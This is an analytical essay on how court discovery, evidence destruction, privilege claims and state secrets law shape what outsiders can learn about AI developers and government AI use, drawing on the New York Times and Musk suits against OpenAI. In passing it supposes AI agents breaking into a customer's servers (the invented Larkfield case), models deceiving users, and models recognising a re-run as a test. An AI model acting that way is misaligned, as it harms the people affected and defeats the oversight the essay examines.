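OpenAI later counted 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' text in the 20 million logs, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. At that rate, all 20 billion stored logs would contain about 24,000. But this is the defendant's own count, and it leaves out close paraphrases and summaries. The publishers instead emphasized the 10.8 million articles they say the companies took.

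The sample may also have missed the period when copying was most common. In March 2026, almost two years after the newspapers' first request, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as "recently discovered". Brundage and colleagues' completeness problem applies to courts too, because the newspapers could not demand logs they did not know existed.

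### Inspecting training data

Plaintiffs' experts normally examine a developer's training data on machines that the developer provides, rather than receiving a copy, because the data is enormous and the developer regards it as a trade secret. In a parallel case in California, authors agreed in 2024 to inspect OpenAI's data on a secured computer with no internet connection at the company's San Francisco office. Reviewers had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they could take notes but not copy the data.

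The experts search with software because there is too much text to read. Both sides in New York have relied heavily on n-gram matching, which looks for identical runs of n consecutive words. A 1,000-word article contains 993 overlapping runs of eight words, and a program can look for each one in the training data. One match might be a common phrase or a quotation, but several hundred in the same order almost certainly mean the data contains the article.

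This kind of search works well in copyright cases because the plaintiffs know which text they are looking for. It would also work for a known dangerous document, such as a published recipe for a poison. It would be much less useful for finding out why a model had started deceiving its users, because the cause may not be any particular passage.

Inspection also leaves the plaintiffs dependent on the developer's computers. *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (The Verge, 2024) reports that the newspapers' lawyers had spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's data by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased some of what the lawyers had gathered. OpenAI says the Times had asked for a change to one of the machines, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times's team had wrongly saved its searches. It says no data was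 lost and the Times needed only to run the searches again. Even on that account, the newspapers had to repeat work because they had stored it on a machine OpenAI controlled.

### What plaintiffs do not get

In a Texas lawsuit, Elon Musk's company xAI accuses Apple and OpenAI of harming competition through the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. A magistrate judge refused xAI's request for OpenAI's source code. The judge also refused to make OpenAI search the emails and files of Jan Leike, who led its research on keeping future AI systems under control until May 2024, when he resigned and publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety. An investigator looking into OpenAI's safety record would want his files, but they have little obvious bearing on whether the deal with Apple hurt a competitor.

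A lawsuit therefore lets the plaintiff examine only part of the company. The newspapers in New York can ask about articles, traffic and money, but they can ask whether OpenAI tested a model properly only if they can connect the test to copyright. If Judge Stein dismisses one of their claims, as he has several times, they also lose the right to demand records that matter only to that claim.

None of the orders in these cases gave a plaintiff a model's weights or the results of a developer's internal safety tests, though the federal rules do not exclude either. People who say a chatbot injured them would have the best case for seeing safety tests, because they may need to prove that the company knew of the danger, as DuPont's opponents did. Weights would be harder to obtain, because a developer would argue that a leak could let competitors or criminals run the model, and that the plaintiffs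 could learn enough by questioning the model. As a compromise, a judge might let an expert examine the weights on the developer's own machines, much as experts now search training data. If a system were suspected of being misaligned, and anyone had grounds to sue, this examination could be the most valuable evidence a court could provide.

Lawyers can also question a company's witnesses under oath before trial. The company has to choose someone to speak for it on listed subjects and prepare that person to answer. In March 2026 Wang found that OpenAI's designated witness, Vinnie Monaco, had not prepared properly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her finding that his answers and the pattern of objections "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. A judge can order a company to try again, but each attempt takes time and money. The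 Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Few people injured by a chatbot, and few local newspapers, could pay for such lawsuits themselves.

### How sealed evidence becomes public

The public gains a right to see evidence covered by a protective order when someone files it with the court to support an argument, and this right is strongest when the judge uses the evidence to decide the case. Such evidence therefore tends to become public late, when the parties ask the judge to rule without a trial (summary judgment) or at trial. Even then, the judge can let the parties black out trade secrets or personal details.

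Many cases end before trial. Anthropic, for example, settled with authors for $1.5 billion over its use of pirated copies of their books. The public knows that the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books because a judge said so in a ruling published a few months earlier. If the two sides had settled before that ruling, much less would have become public.

OpenAI, Microsoft and the newspapers all asked Judge Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that a trial could follow. PPC Land found that the filings were heavily redacted, with traffic figures and revenue comparisons among the details removed. Even the newspapers' July motion to sanction OpenAI for its handling of evidence relied on testimony that the public mostly could not read.

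Some of the material came out later in September, including a message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that AI products posed an "existential threat" to publishers and were "largely substitutive". A copy that replaces the original is much harder to defend as fair use. The filings also include testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who acknowledged that people can get information from a chatbot without visiting its source. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article drafted with AI, reports that a consultant told the trade publication Digiday that Turley's words probably destroyed the fair use defence, while a lawyer told it they were damaging but not decisive.

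OpenAI's lawyers have used the same process against the plaintiffs. In September 2026 they complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed paying for one of the main studies they cited. OpenAI says the court agreed and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. A newspaper story based on that study might have gone unchallenged for much longer, because a reporter's critics cannot demand to know who paid for her sources' research.

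### Musk v. OpenAI

Plaintiffs can also learn what to ask for from other people's lawsuits. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it in its early years, sued the company and Sam Altman in 2024, arguing that they had abandoned the charity's mission for profit. The case went to trial in California in 2026 and revealed more about how OpenAI's leaders behaved in private than most of the leaks had.

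One of the documents was a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017 he wrote that if the company said it was committed to being a nonprofit and changed its form three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI replied that Musk had taken the entries out of context. Brockman presumably never expected anyone else to read the entries, which makes them better evidence of what he thought at the time than his later testimony in court.

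Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified under oath in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors in 2023, accusing Sam Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The board dismissed Altman that November and took him back within days. Outsiders had been guessing at the reasons for almost two years before Sutskever testified. The memo is evidence of what he believed, but it does not prove the accusations, partly because much of its material came from one colleague, Mira Murati.

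After Brockman's journal surfaced in Musk's case, the authors and newspapers in New York asked for it, and in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over portions. In May a judge in the New York case ordered OpenAI to produce testimony that three executives had given in Musk's suit (Weld, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*). Minnesota's lawyers had similarly used the tobacco companies' indexes to find out which documents to demand.

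Musk could bring this case because he had given money to OpenAI and could afford years of litigation. He also owned a competing company, so he had his own reasons to embarrass OpenAI. Lawsuits like his depend on a powerful person's grievance, and they expose what is relevant to that grievance, which may not include the developer's most dangerous conduct.

### The Tumbler Ridge chats

Lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are the closest a court has come to making a safety failure public. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content, but it did not tell the police. It said the conversations had not met its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. She later opened a second account. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs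 sued OpenAI and Altman in California, arguing that the company was negligent.

OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed. It cited a Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications, and privacy rules in British Columbia. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. No Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, the province opposed it, and the police had taken no position. Much of the information had already appeared in the press.

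Corley let the parties black out of the complaints only one person's name and practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons. She ordered them to file the rest publicly by 8 December. The complete logs are in a separate attachment, and the parties still had to agree on which of its passages to propose redacting.

The contrast with New York comes partly from the kind of logs involved. The 20 million conversations belong to strangers whose privacy the judges wanted to protect, so they remain in a secure system. The Tumbler Ridge chats belong to one person who has died, and the plaintiffs quoted them in their complaints, which brought them within the public's right of access. Readers will be able to compare what she wrote with OpenAI's statement that the chats did not justify a call to the police. The plaintiffs will need the company's internal messages to find out who at OpenAI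 read the chats and why they decided against calling.

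## How evidence is lost or withheld: disappearing messages, deleted logs and privilege claims

A court can only order a company to hand over records that still exist and that the company isn't legally entitled to withhold. Several AI developers are accused in court of destroying messages or logs, and OpenAI has successfully fought to keep its lawyers' messages private.

### When a company must keep evidence

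American companies can throw away most of their records until they have reason to expect a lawsuit. From then on they must keep whatever is relevant to it, and failing to do so is called spoliation. A careful company sends staff a legal hold, a written instruction to stop deleting certain records.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits what a federal judge may do about lost electronic evidence. The judge must first find that the company should have kept the information for a lawsuit, that it lost the information because it did not take reasonable steps, and that nothing can restore or replace it. The rule does not apply to anything lost before the company had a duty to keep it. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the text with the drafting committee's notes.

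The judge's options then depend on the company's intent. If the loss hurt the other side but the company did not intend to deprive it of the evidence, the judge may do no more than cure the harm, for example by barring the company from using some related evidence or by letting the lawyers tell the jury about the loss. If the company did intend to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury that it may, or must, presume the lost information was unfavourable to the company, or may even decide the whole case against the company.

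Before 2015, some courts told juries they could assume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the company that lost it, even if the company had only been negligent. The federal rules committee ended the practice because carelessly lost evidence might have helped either side. This reasoning is fair, but it makes a developer that deletes its logs without reading them safer from such an instruction than one that reads them first.

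### Disappearing messages

The best-documented case of ephemeral messaging, which deletes messages after a fixed time, is Google's. For years its chat program erased one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. When Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google put about 360 employees under a legal hold but let them decide which chats to keep, although it could have switched the history on for all of them. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the lawsuit. At the trial that autumn he told the jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic. Nobody knows how much his instruction affected the verdict, because the jurors also saw many documents that had survived.

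Two other federal judges heard the same complaint from the Justice Department and imposed no penalty. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search. He said a sanction over the chats would not change that result, but warned that companies that leave preservation to their employees do so at their own risk. Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in April 2025, in a case about advertising technology, that Google's conduct might well deserve a sanction, but she had enough other evidence to rule against the company.

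Google lost all three cases because it had kept so many other records. The penalty for losing messages would help an investigator less if she had few other documents, even though she would need it more. A jury can presume that lost messages were damaging, but neither the jury nor the public can learn from those messages who knew what.

In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence in the Texas lawsuit over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. It said xAI had told staff to use tools that delete messages automatically, including Signal and xAI's sister product XChat, when xAI was already planning to sue. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*, OpenAI also complained that xAI and X had produced no emails, texts or Signal messages. It asked the court to stop their employees using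 the tools and to appoint a neutral forensic inspector. These are only allegations, made by a company that xAI was suing. If they are true, xAI has less excuse than Google had, because a company planning a lawsuit knows before anyone else that it must keep its messages.

OpenAI may find some of what it wants in Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails. In June 2026 Judge Mark Pittman refused to let xAI keep them out of the case, according to MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk’s attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026). Disappearing messages also have honest uses, such as limiting what a hacker can copy after getting into a company's messaging system, as one did at OpenAI in 2023.

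State courts can be stricter than federal ones. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Imposes Sanctions For Spoliation Of Signal Messages* (2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit over the wrestling company WWE's merger. WWE's controlling shareholder and senior officers had received legal holds but kept using Signal, and they changed its deletion settings several times, often around important moments in the deal. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster found that they had destroyed messages at least recklessly. He did not have to find intent, which federal Rule 37(e) requires for its harshest penalties. He presumed certain facts in the plaintiffs' favour, including that the shareholder had chosen the buyer before WWE began its formal review, and the defendants can rebut them only with clear and convincing evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, so investors who believed that directors had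 hidden a danger could sue in the same court.

### Deleted logs and hidden search tools

The newspapers suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT conversations stay searchable for about 30 days before the company deletes or compresses them. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting them. Law360's *OpenAI* reports that Magistrate Judge Wang refused to order the company to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI said it could not pick out the conversations that mentioned the newspapers' work.

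On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the order covered temporary chats and data from paying customers who connect their own software to the models. OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy, but Judge Stein left the order in place. He reasoned that some users probably delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

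In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting logs it had to keep and of hiding for two years that it could search its data (The New York Times, *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions*, 2026).

On the first accusation, the newspapers say that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations, deleted billions more, and destroyed nearly all the logs from customers who connect their own software. The compressed logs are not lost, since OpenAI decompressed some to make the 20-million-conversation sample. The deleted logs are gone, but Wang's refusal in January 2025 gives OpenAI some defence for deletions before May. The newspapers reply that she refused because OpenAI had misled her about what it could do.

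Deletions after the May order are harder to excuse. The newspapers say OpenAI replaced over a million conversations they had chosen for the sample because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, although those two figures add up to about 9%. They claim OpenAI's witness, Vinnie Monaco, admitted that the company had considered how to comply and then taken no steps. The public version of the filing omits most of his words, so outsiders cannot check that summary.

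The second accusation concerns Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure how often ChatGPT repeated text from its training data. In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyers told Wang that the company had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025 Monaco swore that it had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content. The newspapers say that Giraffe staff had already built such tools, and that by June 2023 they had collected 78 million conversations and removed the identifying details. Those conversations make up most of the 88 million logs that Wang later ordered OpenAI to produce.

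The newspapers first saw the name Giraffe in June 2024, in a list of search terms that OpenAI had sent them. A year later they asked for a Giraffe dataset because they believed it contained an analysis of real conversations, and OpenAI's lawyers told them this belief "was mistaken". The newspapers say Monaco revealed the extent of the searches only in April 2026, after the deadline for gathering evidence.

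Even if all this is accurate, OpenAI has a partial defense. Searching 78 million prepared conversations is much easier than searching billions in compressed storage, and OpenAI's lawyers told the court that Giraffe addressed a different question with unrepresentative data. But a statement that is true of the whole archive can still mislead a judge who doesn't know about the smaller set.

OpenAI's lawyers also wrote in May 2026 that the 78 million conversations had been available for over a year on the machine where the newspapers' experts inspected training data. If so, the newspapers spent months demanding a file they could already open. A program that searched everything on the machine for chat-like text might have found it, if OpenAI had allowed the program. The newspapers complain that OpenAI refused to install some of their software.

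A judge has supported another complaint, about OpenAI's redactions. The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, roughly a thousand for each conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a week later. No team of people could have made that many redactions, so AI makes it easier for companies to withhold evidence as well as for their opponents to read it.

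In mid-August, OpenAI denied in its response to the motion that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search, according to Law360 (Moreno, 2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claims that the newspapers want an "end run around proving their case" and that OpenAI had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence.

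The newspapers want Wang and Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, which would exclude its count of 24 word-for-word reproductions. They also want the court to accept as fact, and tell the jury, that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying. If that finding rested on the deleted logs alone, it would closely resemble the presumption that Rule 37(e) allows only for intentional loss. The newspapers therefore also rely on Rule 37(b), which allows sanctions for disobeying a court order without proof of bad faith. They also invoke the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, but according to the committee's notes, judges cannot use this power to get around Rule 37(e). Their strongest argument is therefore probably that OpenAI disobeyed the May order. The motion still appears to be undecided.

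### Conversations with lawyers

Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a deletion by discussing it with counsel. The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege if the client used the lawyer's advice to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. In New York's federal courts, a plaintiff must show probable cause to believe that the client did so. Proof that the client sought advice about past illegal conduct is not enough.

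OpenAI's dispute concerns two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it deleted in 2022. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes them as copies of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. The reasons for the deletion could change the damages by billions of dollars, because American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone infringes knowingly, against the usual maximum of $30,000. OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for more detail, it withdrew that explanation and claimed all of its reasons were privileged.

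Wang read the internal messages herself. Most of those in a Slack channel originally named "excise-libgen" contained no request for legal advice, she found, although OpenAI's in-house lawyers were members, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*. In October 2025 she ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the disputed messages and emails. In November she ordered it to produce the lawyers' communications and let the plaintiffs question the lawyers. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* explains that she found OpenAI had given up its privilege by disclosing one reason for the deletion, by repeatedly changing its position, and by denying that it had knowingly infringed. She found too little evidence for the crime-fraud exception.

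Judge Stein reversed the November order in February 2026, finding that OpenAI "did not disclose material protected by the attorney-client privilege", according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that he had said at a hearing that it was "not a good look" for OpenAI to waver. The plaintiffs can use what staff wrote to each other about the deletion, but not what the lawyers advised. One law professor asked why OpenAI would fight so hard if the lawyers' messages confirmed its harmless explanation. The question is reasonable, although companies also defend privilege out of habit, because giving it up in one case can hurt them in others.

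Copying a lawyer into ordinary business messages does not make them privileged, but if a company claims they are, the other side has to challenge each claim and a judge has to read the messages. Judge Brinkema criticised Google for misusing privilege in this way.

### Records of what a model did

These rules work worse for a dangerous model than for a copyright dispute. A developer that has not noticed the danger has no reason to expect a lawsuit, so it can lawfully go on deleting logs. Suppose that half of all one-off incidents reach an outsider within m days, at a steady rate, and that the developer keeps its logs for r days. The chance that the log still exists when the outsider hears of the incident is

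P = 1 − 2^(−r/m)

If half of incidents come out within a year and the developer keeps logs for 30 days, the chance that the logs still exist when an incident comes out is about 5.5%. Keeping them for a year raises it to 50%. Continuing misconduct is easier to prove because recent logs would survive even after the earliest ones had been deleted.

Deleting messages can also hide when a company's duty to keep evidence began. In the invented Larkfield case, the duty to keep the agent's log probably began when the engineer told her manager about the login, since a company whose software has broken into a customer's servers can expect to be sued. But once the chat program had deleted her message, Larkfield could say that it knew nothing and had deleted the log on its usual schedule.

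Outsiders can trigger a company's duty to preserve evidence by writing to it. The customer doesn't need proof to send Larkfield a letter asking it to keep its logs, but the customer has to notice the strange login first. An AI tool that checked the customer's own server records every night could find the login while the agent's log still existed. Courts can also act quickly once a case begins. In October 2026 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents earlier than usual in a trade secrets lawsuit brought by Apple (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). The judge called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken".

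A developer that had lost its logs might offer to run the model again on the same task. If a court accepted the new run as a replacement for the logs, Rule 37(e) would allow no penalty for losing them. A second run would be a poor substitute, though, since models don't behave identically every time and might recognise it as a test. Even surviving logs can be hard to use. The newspapers' filing quotes OpenAI as saying it has no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

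Privacy and cost are good reasons to delete customers' chats, but they apply less to internal deployment, where the logs mostly record the company's own software and staff. Laws requiring developers to keep these logs would help. However, the committee warns in its notes that breaking a separate record-keeping rule does not by itself prove that a company breached its duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

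A developer could also use privilege to withhold what it learns after an incident. The logs are not privileged, but a company can have its lawyers commission the investigation and then claim privilege over the report. The newspapers cite an entry in OpenAI's list of withheld documents that OpenAI describes as "prepared at the direction of" its outside lawyers. In the spring of 2026 Wang declined, at least for the time being, to make OpenAI hand over or list the Giraffe tests it had run since the lawsuit began. Judges do not always accept such claims. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia made the bank Capital One produce a report on a data breach that its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report for its business anyway. An AI developer whose model had broken into another company would also need such a report for its business.

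## Why government use of AI is harder to expose

A company that destroys or withholds evidence has to answer to a judge, but an American agency that uses AI in secret can often lawfully refuse to say whether it has any evidence. An outsider who suspected such a use would normally ask for documents, then try to sue, and in the end depend on the few people allowed to read the files.

### Requests for documents

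A 2009 executive order lets officials classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order forbids them to classify information to hide a violation of the law. But other officials in the executive branch enforce that rule, and an employee who gives a classified file to a reporter risks prison.

The Freedom of Information Act, which Carl Stern used to find out what COINTELPRO was, has nine exemptions. The first covers classified material. The third covers information that another statute protects from disclosure, and a 1959 law protects almost everything about the NSA's activities. The fourth covers confidential commercial information, so an agency can withhold parts of its contract with an AI developer even if nothing in the contract is classified.

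An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep that story out of the press, and the CIA would not say whether it had any. In 1976 a federal appeals court allowed such answers if the agency publicly explained its reasons as fully as it could. These answers can protect secrets, because if the CIA told everyone it had never watched that it had no file on them, anyone who got a refusal would know they had been watched. But the person asking cannot tell whether the records exist.

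Better analysis would help a little here. A Glomar response fails if officials have already acknowledged the activity. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the president and others had discussed the strikes publicly. Software could search every speech, hearing and contract notice for similar acknowledgments. It could also compare copies of the same document from two agencies, which sometimes black out different lines. But defeating a Glomar response may not get the records released. After the 2013 ruling, the CIA admitted that it had records but kept withholding them, and the courts allowed it.

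AI may even make agencies more secretive. Courts accept the argument that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when somebody combines them. That argument becomes more convincing as software gets better at combining information.

In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the NSA under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain its studies, roadmaps and reports on its use of AI. NSA officials had already talked about AI in public, but the act's exemptions give the most protection to the details that would matter to a critic.

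### What the public inventories leave out

Since 2020 most federal agencies have had to publish yearly lists of the ways they use AI. The lists for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. They leave out national security systems, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish lists at all. The legal definition of a national security system covers intelligence work, command of military forces, weapons, and anything that handles classified information. So a program that summarises visa applications would normally appear on a list, but one that summarises intercepted emails would not.

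The government may well have lists of its defence and intelligence agencies' high-impact AI uses. In October 2024 the Biden administration told those agencies to draw up such lists every year and report them to the White House, not to the public.

An AI tool could compare the published lists from year to year and match them against contracts, budgets and job advertisements to find uses that an agency had dropped or never declared. This would work best on agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security, which do some secret work but also have to publish a good deal. It could show that an agency had bought a tool, but would rarely show whom the agency had used it on.

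### Proving that the surveillance reached you

To sue, a plaintiff must have standing, which means she must show that the conduct she complains about has injured her or is about to. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when they were talking to Americans. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups whose work involved calls to likely targets sued at once. The Supreme Court threw out their challenge in 2013 for lack of standing, in Clapper v. Amnesty International.

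Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion listed five things that would have to happen before the plaintiffs were harmed. The government would have to target their foreign contacts, use Section 702 rather than some other power, get approval from the surveillance court, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations in the process. If each were independently 90% likely, the chance of all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, which falls short of the "certainly impending" injury the Court required. Some of the plaintiffs had paid for flights to talk to contacts in person, but the majority said they could not create an injury by spending money on precautions. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception about as likely as most future events that people take for granted.

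The government had assured the justices that somebody would be able to challenge the law, because prosecutors had to notify any defendant against whom they used evidence obtained under it. Prosecutors turned out not to have been giving this notice. The Justice Department sent the first one in October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

Better analysis can help plaintiffs show standing, but that may not be enough to get a trial. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that its users' communications numbered more than a trillion a year and crossed every major internet link into the United States. It argued that the NSA must therefore have copied some of them if it was monitoring even one link in the way that public documents suggested. In 2017 a federal appeals court found this plausible. In 2021 the same court agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to justify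 a trial, but ended the case because a trial would have required evidence protected as state secrets.

Someone flagged by a secret AI system would have a harder time than Wikimedia. An AI tool might detect that people who wrote about a certain subject were being stopped at airports unusually often. That would be good evidence about the group, but a court would still ask each plaintiff to show that the secret system had flagged her, rather than that she was stopped by chance or because of an ordinary tip.

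### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege is the US government's power to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. Its modern form comes from United States v. Reynolds (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine men. The widows of three of them, civilian engineers, sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force said that the plane had been testing secret electronic equipment and that releasing the report would harm national security.

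The trial judge offered to read the report in private. The government refused to show it to him, so he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without reading the report either. It held that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege, and that a judge must then decide whether disclosure creates a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If it does, the evidence stays out, however badly the other side needs it. The widows settled for less than the judge had awarded them.

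The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found a copy online. It described an engine fire, crew mistakes, and a failure to fit heat shields that the Air Force had ordered for the engines. It said almost nothing about the secret equipment. An appeals court rejected the families' attempt to reopen the case in 2005. The judges reasoned that the Air Force's claim was not clearly a lie, because the Air Force might have meant that the report would reveal how the B-29 worked or what its mission was. That reading is generous but possible. Any judge who had read the report in 1950 could have spotted the problem without AI by asking what in it was secret.

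A valid claim of privilege does not automatically end a case. The judge removes the secret evidence and decides whether the case can continue without it. For example, a man might sue an agency because its AI system put him on a watch list for his religion. The judge could dismiss his case for any of three reasons. He may be unable to prove that the list exists without the secret evidence. Or he may have enough evidence from other sources, but the agency says it had a lawful reason for listing him, and that reason is secret. A court can't fairly rule against the agency without hearing its defence. Or the judge may decide that any trial would inevitably reveal secrets, whatever each side tried to prove.

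The second problem arose in FBI v. Fazaga (2022). In 2006 and 2007 the FBI paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to pose as a convert at mosques in Southern California and record people there. He later talked about it in public, so the three Muslim men who sued knew a great deal about the operation. The government claimed privilege over whom it had investigated and why. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had replaced the privilege in 1978 with a rule that lets judges examine surveillance evidence in private. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument but did not decide whether the case had to be dismissed.

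One day earlier, the Court had decided a case that limits what analysis of public sources can achieve. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and the European Court of Human Rights had already concluded that the prison existed. The justices still upheld the state secrets privilege, because confirmation from insiders would damage the CIA's relations with foreign services in a way that press reports would not. Evidence of a secret programme that an AI system pieced together from public data might likewise convince the public but fail in court.

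### What the secrecy protects

The government has good reasons for much of this secrecy. Someone who learned which patterns a surveillance system looks for could avoid them, and an army that learned which images confuse an enemy's targeting software could paint its vehicles to match. A 2026 staff report from the government's privacy board also credits Section 702 with helping diplomats who were negotiating the release of American hostages, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

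Another argument is that voters choose the president but not the managers of AI companies or the editors of newspapers. AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in a court brief that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

These arguments are strongest for operational details such as targets, sources and technical weaknesses, and much weaker for the rules. Agencies can publish what they think the law allows, and how often they use a power, without warning any particular target. The intelligence agencies already publish some of these figures each year. The FBI searched Section 702 data for Americans' information 7,413 times in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but far below the more than 57,000 in 2023.

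### The overseers with clearance

Since the Church Committee's investigation in the 1970s, the United States has dealt with this problem by letting a few trusted people see the secrets on everyone else's behalf. AI tools would help these people more than they would help any outsider. In the invented calculation at the start, the chance that an outsider obtained the record was 0.2. For a secret programme it might be 0.02, so a tool that spotted every clue would raise the chance of exposure only from 0.4% to 0.8%. For an overseer who could already read everything, the same tool would raise the chance of finding and proving the wrongdoing from 20% to 40%. This assumes that the overseer is independent and has the staff to use the tool, and in 2026 there is reason to doubt both.

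**Intelligence committees.** The law requires the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", although it may brief only eight congressional leaders on the most sensitive covert operations. Members can't normally repeat what they learn. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record. A member who did that today could still lose a committee seat. Democrats will take over the chairs in January 2027, which should make difficult questions more likely.

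**Inspectors general** are investigators inside each agency who can read its files and report to Congress. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed twelve cases in ten years in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not give them their jobs back. In 2026 the Supreme Court's Slaughter decision widened the president's power to dismiss officials, with few exceptions, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. An inspector who found that the White House was misusing AI would have to consider the risk of being fired.

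The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for Section 702 surveillance every year. It usually hears only the government's side and learns about violations mostly because agencies report their own. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) cites a May 2025 New York Times report that the FBI had closed an office, set up in 2020, that looked for misuse of surveillance. If fewer people inside the FBI look for violations, the court will probably hear of fewer, and the drop could be mistaken for better compliance.

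The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and can examine classified programmes. Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. According to The Record, the board cannot open or close projects without three members, although staff may continue work it has already approved. Travis LeBlanc, one of the fired members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that Williams works only part-time. A judge overturned the firings, but the government's appeal was still pending in November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the fired members' lawyer argued on appeal that Congress had deliberately made the board independent of the president.

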